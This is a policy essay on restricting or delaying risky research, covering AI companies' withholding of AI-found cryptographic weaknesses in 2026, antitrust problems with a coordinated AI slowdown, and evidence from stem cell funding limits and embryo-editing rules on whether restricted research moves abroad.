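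In 2026 companies usually stage a release by giving some customers access first, instead of releasing smaller models first. When OpenAI announced its upcoming Astra model, it planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI can withdraw that access later, which it could not do with downloaded copies of GPT-2.

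Conferences have less control over what researchers release. Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required authors to complete a checklist that covers possible harms. Its organisers can send a paper to ethics reviewers and reject it, but the author can still post the paper online the same day. Authors can also withhold code if they give a reason, so the checklist doesn't prevent secrecy either.

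Companies make most of these decisions privately, and unlike a journal's refusal, the decisions normally leave no public trace. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and had made internal approval harder to get, to protect its competitive position.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, direct competitors, announced a much more serious case of withholding. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement published by OpenAI, the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses existed but were not an immediate threat and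 did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedules.

The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They kept the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported them. Internally, they restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

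US officials had already responded in public on December 2. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, MeriTalk reported in *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent AI advances did not present an immediate and widespread threat. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. The agency kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

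The NSA reportedly wanted more than secrecy. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times wrote that the agency had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with it. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's question about this. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) concluded from the companies' joint statement that they were apparently still running encryption tests. In that statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". If AFP is right, the companies continued their experiments after agreeing to hide the results.

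In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the agency's effort to "a secret regulatory regime". The 1981 scheme was also voluntary, but its terms were public and authors could take a dispute to an advisory committee. No such terms are public for the 2026 request. The companies may also have found the request harder to refuse because the government had used export controls to shut off two Anthropic models months before.

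### What secrecy costs

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, by which time customers should have a fix. But no single company can fix a weakness in a widely used cryptographic algorithm. Thousands of organisations have to replace the algorithm, some of them in equipment they cannot update. Keeping the details secret gives them time but also makes their work harder, because an operator who doesn't know which algorithm is weak has to list every use of older cryptography and guess which to replace first.

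Secrecy also leaves room for rumours. Faisal reported online speculation that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. The speculation unsettled cryptocurrency markets, although the findings had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. The companies' statement came two days after the New York Times report.

Independent checking suffers too. In July 2026 Anthropic published two other attacks that an AI model had helped find, on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains why the HAWK attack was much easier to verify. The full attack on a weaker version of HAWK ran in a few hours, so anyone with the code could see it recover keys and forge signatures. The AES result was a subtler reduction in the work an attacker needs.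 A computer can check a proof of such a claim, but a human expert often still has to confirm that the proof concerns the right claim.

A company with a practical attack could prove it without revealing the method, for example by recovering a secret key created by independent cryptographers. That would not work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to carry out. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the companies and on officials who have seen classified material. Whitehouse's confirmation is good evidence that the findings are real, but other cryptographers still can't look for the same weakness in related algorithms.

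### Safety or profit?

A company can keep the same information secret for both competitive and safety reasons. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training method and data, and cited both. Anthropic also gave both reasons for redacting METR's evidence. Outsiders can't observe an executive's motives directly, but they can look at how the company treats different findings and what it gives up by holding back.

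By this standard, the cryptography case looks more like restraint for safety than the GPT-4 report does. Anthropic publicly described the July attacks, which its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) said did not affect any production systems. On November 30 it disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today. Days later the company withheld findings that were more dangerous because they concerned algorithms in current use. It also gave up scientific credit, since nobody can yet cite or check the withheld findings.

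The companies still had something to gain from their announcement, which advertised the abilities of unreleased models while, as Axios reported in September, both were aiming for record-breaking stock market listings. They have also given no date or condition for publishing the methods. A promise to publish once most systems had moved to the new standards would be easy to understand and would make indefinite secrecy harder to justify.

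Independent access is probably the best general test of why a company is withholding information. A company that fears misuse can still show its evidence to a regulator or an outside expert under strict rules, while one that mainly wants to stay ahead of competitors has less reason to. Outsiders also have reason to be suspicious when a company withholds bad news about its own product, such as a failed safety test, because that information often helps customers more than attackers.

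### Why competitors hesitate to slow down together

A company loses less by holding back if its competitors accept the same limits. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training and work on Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Such a pause gives rivals time to catch up. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, beginning with independent evaluators working inside each company. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

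Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They rely on the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs say a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that the law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

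In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts allow some cooperation under the "rule of reason", in which they examine an agreement's actual effect on competition. But they can condemn a plain agreement to reduce output without that inquiry, and private plaintiffs who win can collect triple damages.

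The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving that an agreement existed. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, but an executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily promised to delay a model. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling doesn't settle whether the companies agreed to anything. Even a weak case can discourage open discussion of safety, since the plaintiffs are using Amodei's acknowledgement of the antitrust problem against Anthropic.

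Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

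The request met suspicion from several political directions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that joint pacing and heavy regulation would protect established companies from newcomers. The worry is reasonable, because a leading company benefits most when everybody slows down. But the danger may still be real, and an agreement that bound only the largest developers would leave newcomers free to catch up.

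Antitrust officials mostly think that existing law allows enough cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could probably share a jailbreak or an incident report on the same basis. The December statement on cryptography also looks fairly safe legally, since it concerned vulnerabilities and a change of security standards. An agreement on when to train or release a model carries much more legal risk because it directly affects what customers can buy.

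In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quoted seven unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted official guidance instead. One warned that industries had a long history of using safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition. Others feared that Congress would write a rigid or incoherent law, whereas an agency can correct its guidance. The sample is small, but the experts' view is close to that of the officials.

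The Justice Department can give such guidance in a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a plan. It relaunched the programme in July 2026. In August it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A court may find such a letter persuasive, but a letter doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing, so even a favourable one would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

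Existing statutes give only partial antitrust protection to companies that agree to postpone research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies that register a joint research project limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. But the law is meant for companies that do research together, so it fits an agreement to postpone research badly. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow production would be new, and would need a president who wanted a slowdown.

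A law requiring every large developer to wait would avoid most of this problem, because no company would need a promise from its competitors. The plaintiffs in the September case do not object to companies asking Congress for one.

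## Does restricted research stop, or move elsewhere?

A law that made every large American developer wait would not bind developers in other countries. Scientists who face a limit can stop, find funding without the limit, or work where it doesn't apply. The best measurements of how they respond come from biology, where the US government restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001.

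### The stem cell policy of 2001

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. A University of Wisconsin group first isolated human ones in 1998, with money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for work on stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed, but not on newer ones. Scientists could still study any line with private or state money. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

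Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what American scientists would have published without the policy by comparing human embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in the same year, and the two were similarly exciting, but no funding limit affected RNA interference. The study started with 16 leading papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted the later papers that cited them each year, separately for authors in the United States and abroad. If American follow-up work lagged behind foreign work on stem cells but not on RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

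American output was 35–40% below the expected level. The gap was 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

The August policy cannot explain the whole gap in 2001, because a project takes about six months to a year to produce a paper. The new administration had already put stem cell grant applications on hold while it reviewed the rules, so uncertainty alone may have discouraged some scientists. When Furman and colleagues compared against other kinds of stem cell research, the gap was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that result less, because scientists who gave up human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse or adult cells. Such switching also matters for safety rules, since a rule that moved scientists to a less dangerous experiment would have achieved its purpose.

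After 2003, the 25 leading research universities recovered first and almost completely. Other American institutions were still somewhat behind when the study ended. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006, but few universities could raise that much. Scientists also had to keep privately funded work separate from anything the government paid for. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said this burden had led him to limit his work in the field, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

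### The money that filled the gap

California made the largest public commitment in November 2004, when its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research. But lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007, and the first state to pay for research projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005. State money therefore came too late to start the recovery in 2004. Private donors and foreign partners are a better explanation, although nobody has precise figures for private funding.

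State funding mattered more after about 2007. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that publications had followed similar trends until then in states with and without their own programmes. Output then rose in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that had never funded it. California produced 30% of American publications in the field and Massachusetts 12%, but both were already strong in biology, so state funding does not explain their whole lead.

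The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the federal limit had helped the field by prompting states, industry and philanthropists to fund it, which increased total funding. Spending figures give this some support, since states provided $250 million in 2007, while NIH spent about $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in fiscal 2008. But only a limited part of the money states had approved had reached laboratories by 2007, and nobody knows what the federal government would have spent without the limit.

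Vakili and colleagues also concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, and American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference. This is compatible with the earlier study because only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so even a severe early shortfall would barely change the total. The limit delayed American scientists by a few years at the start, and a similar delay could matter a great deal in a faster-moving field.

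### Did the work go abroad?

Vakili and colleagues sorted other countries by whether their laws or customs restricted research on human embryonic stem cells. Ten restrictive countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on stem cells. Thirty-four permissive countries produced 37% and 54%, respectively. National restrictions seem to have kept much of the work out of the countries that imposed them, while scientists elsewhere did more of it. The sorting required some judgement and did not account for changes in a country's rules during the period.

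American scientists also moved part of their work abroad through collaboration. Almost 30% of their papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, and they worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in the comparison fields. The shift was strongest for the creation of new cell lines, which the federal limit had targeted.

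Neither study shows how many American experiments reappeared abroad. Furman and colleagues measured American output relative to foreign output, so a gap could mean that Americans did less, that foreigners did more, or both. The studies also provide little evidence about safety, because much of the work went to countries such as the United Kingdom, which licensed it. Bush objected to the destruction of embryos, and his policy kept federal money away from new cell lines, but it could not stop other people from creating them.

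### Gene-edited embryos

Heritable embryo editing makes genetic changes that a resulting child could pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Investigators in Guangdong province reported that he had raised the money himself and avoided supervision.

China had banned such pregnancies in 2003, but the rules carried no criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen therefore convicted He of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has specifically covered implanting an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Guidelines issued in 2024 also rule out clinical research on heritable editing. He had broken a weak rule at home rather than moving abroad to escape a strict one, and the government responded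 by strengthening the rule.

The United States restricts the clinical use of genetically modified embryos much more than laboratory research on them. The ban on federal funding for embryo research does not apply to private money. However, a company that wanted to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a clinical trial, and Congress has forbidden the agency to consider such requests. Congress did this through a rider, a clause attached to a spending law that President Obama signed on December 18, 2015, according to *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016). Under later wording quoted by ERLC (2023), a Southern Baptist advocacy group, such a request is "deemed to have not been received".

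Congress has to keep renewing the rider. In 2019, after He Jiankui's experiment, some scientists and ethicists wanted to drop it so that the FDA could review editing like any other new treatment. According to Scientific American, Representative Robert Aderholt replied that there were "too many unknowns", and lawmakers kept the rider. The House included it again in a spending bill passed in June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*), but the Senate has not passed its version. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a stopgap law funds the government until December 11, and such laws normally carry existing conditions forward.

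Several companies have nevertheless entered the field with private money since 2025. Origin Genomics, in New York, uses stem cells from donated embryos to test tools for correcting inherited diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the bar, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie earlier co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio as another company that hopes to use edited embryos in pregnancies.

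Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30 million from backers who include OpenAI's Sam Altman. It has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, according to press reports relayed in *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovenian parenting site Bibaleze. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company plans only preclinical work for now and will publish the results, good or bad, before it considers a trial.

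None of these companies has a special permission, so each has to follow the rules of the place where it works:

| Place | Privately funded laboratory work on edited embryos | Starting a pregnancy with one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful under federal law, though some states restrict embryo research | Not lawful without an FDA permission that the rider makes impossible |
| United Kingdom | Lawful with a licence, for up to 14 days | A crime |
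| China | Lawful within ethics rules, for up to 14 days | A crime since 2021 |

A company could look for a country with looser rules. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism". Something similar has already happened. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy whose embryo contained a donor's mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes. Zhang's team had created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, because the FDA had not approved the technique. In 2017 the agency told Zhang to stop marketing the treatment and warned that exporting such embryos was also unlawful. An American company that wanted to avoid the FDA would probably have to do more than the embryo transfer abroad.

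### How easily could AI research move?

A frontier training run is harder to move abroad than the work of Zhang's team, which needed a clinic, a few specialists and travel. It requires tens of thousands of chips in a data centre that can use as much electricity as a town. A company cannot quickly rebuild that abroad, and most of the existing capacity is in the United States. In March 2025 the country had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's sample of large AI clusters, compared with about 15% for China. The sample is incomplete, but the difference is so large that better coverage would probably not reverse it.

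Moving a single experiment is easier if someone abroad already has spare chips. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the data on the drives to train models on rented servers with Nvidia chips, which US rules kept them from buying at home. A US company facing a domestic limit could similarly send a training job to a foreign data centre. But a rented cluster of a few hundred servers is far too small to replace the largest American sites.

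Researchers can move more easily than data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, Zurich and Tokyo, so some researchers could leave the United States without changing employer, though they would still need access to the company's computers. If the law also covered the company's work abroad, they would have to join or found a foreign company to continue the research.

Methods spread most easily. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and kept the details secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, along with its weights and a paper explaining the training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate covers only released models, so the gap with the strongest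 internal ones is probably larger. A limit on new training runs would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

Users can get around a national block on a finished AI model almost at once. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied what happened when Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI block ChatGPT there in 2023. They found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. The study is poor evidence about whether frontier training would move, because it covers customers, who needed only a different connection.

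Governments can also make moving less profitable by controlling what companies may sell at home. Drug companies increasingly run early trials in China and Australia. In response, according to Newberger and colleagues, a House committee wants to simplify American procedures for starting a trial and have the FDA disregard early trial data from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An AI law could likewise bar from the American market any model whose developer had skipped the required tests, wherever the model was trained. That threat would be weaker against a company that used its model only internally.

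### Do unilateral limits help less careful developers?

Opponents of unilateral limits argue that careful researchers obey them while careless ones continue, so the country with the limit loses expertise and influence and the world is no safer. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports a similar fear from a workshop of 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers on the 2024 US pathogen policy. They worried that rules covering only federally funded work would push research to less regulated places at home and abroad. The study did not measure whether any research moved. The July 2026 policy still leaves most research without federal funding uncovered.

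Whether the opponents are right depends partly on how much of the restricted research moves and how much more dangerous it becomes. Suppose the danger is a laboratory accident, and half of the restricted experiments move while the rest stop. Total risk still falls if the experiments that move become less than twice as dangerous. More generally, if a fraction *d* of the work moves and its danger rises by a factor of *k*, the restriction reduces this risk as long as *d* × *k* is less than 1.

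This calculation fails when the danger comes from the result of the research. If one laboratory publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it hardly matters that ten others stopped. A limit can then only delay the danger. The stem cell policy held American scientists back for about three years before they began to recover. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, so a limit on American AI companies alone would probably produce a much shorter delay, unless it slowed Chinese developers too. Even a few months could be useful if governments and companies used them to fix software or improve tests.

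Supporters of limits add that a visible norm can spread. After the outcry over He's experiment, China made what he had done a specific crime, and nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo beyond the three children in that project. This is encouraging, but most scientists still consider embryo editing too immature to use, so it is too early to tell whether the norm will hold once the technique looks safe and profitable.

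Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding rule most when the field was exciting, other money was available and they disagreed with the reason for the rule. AI research clearly meets the first two conditions. But limits have more support in AI than they had among stem cell scientists, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked for ways to slow down. Their employers and investors may still prefer to move the research elsewhere.

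The biological evidence shows that a unilateral limit can slow research, but not whether AI work would go to less careful developers. Chinese companies, for example, already have to put some AI projects through ethics review, but outsiders know little about how strictly they do so. Frontier training's dependence on large data centres is the best reason to expect it to relocate more slowly than embryo research. If the United States imposed a limit, officials could watch chip orders, cloud contracts and hiring abroad for signs that work was leaving, and change the rule before most of it had gone.
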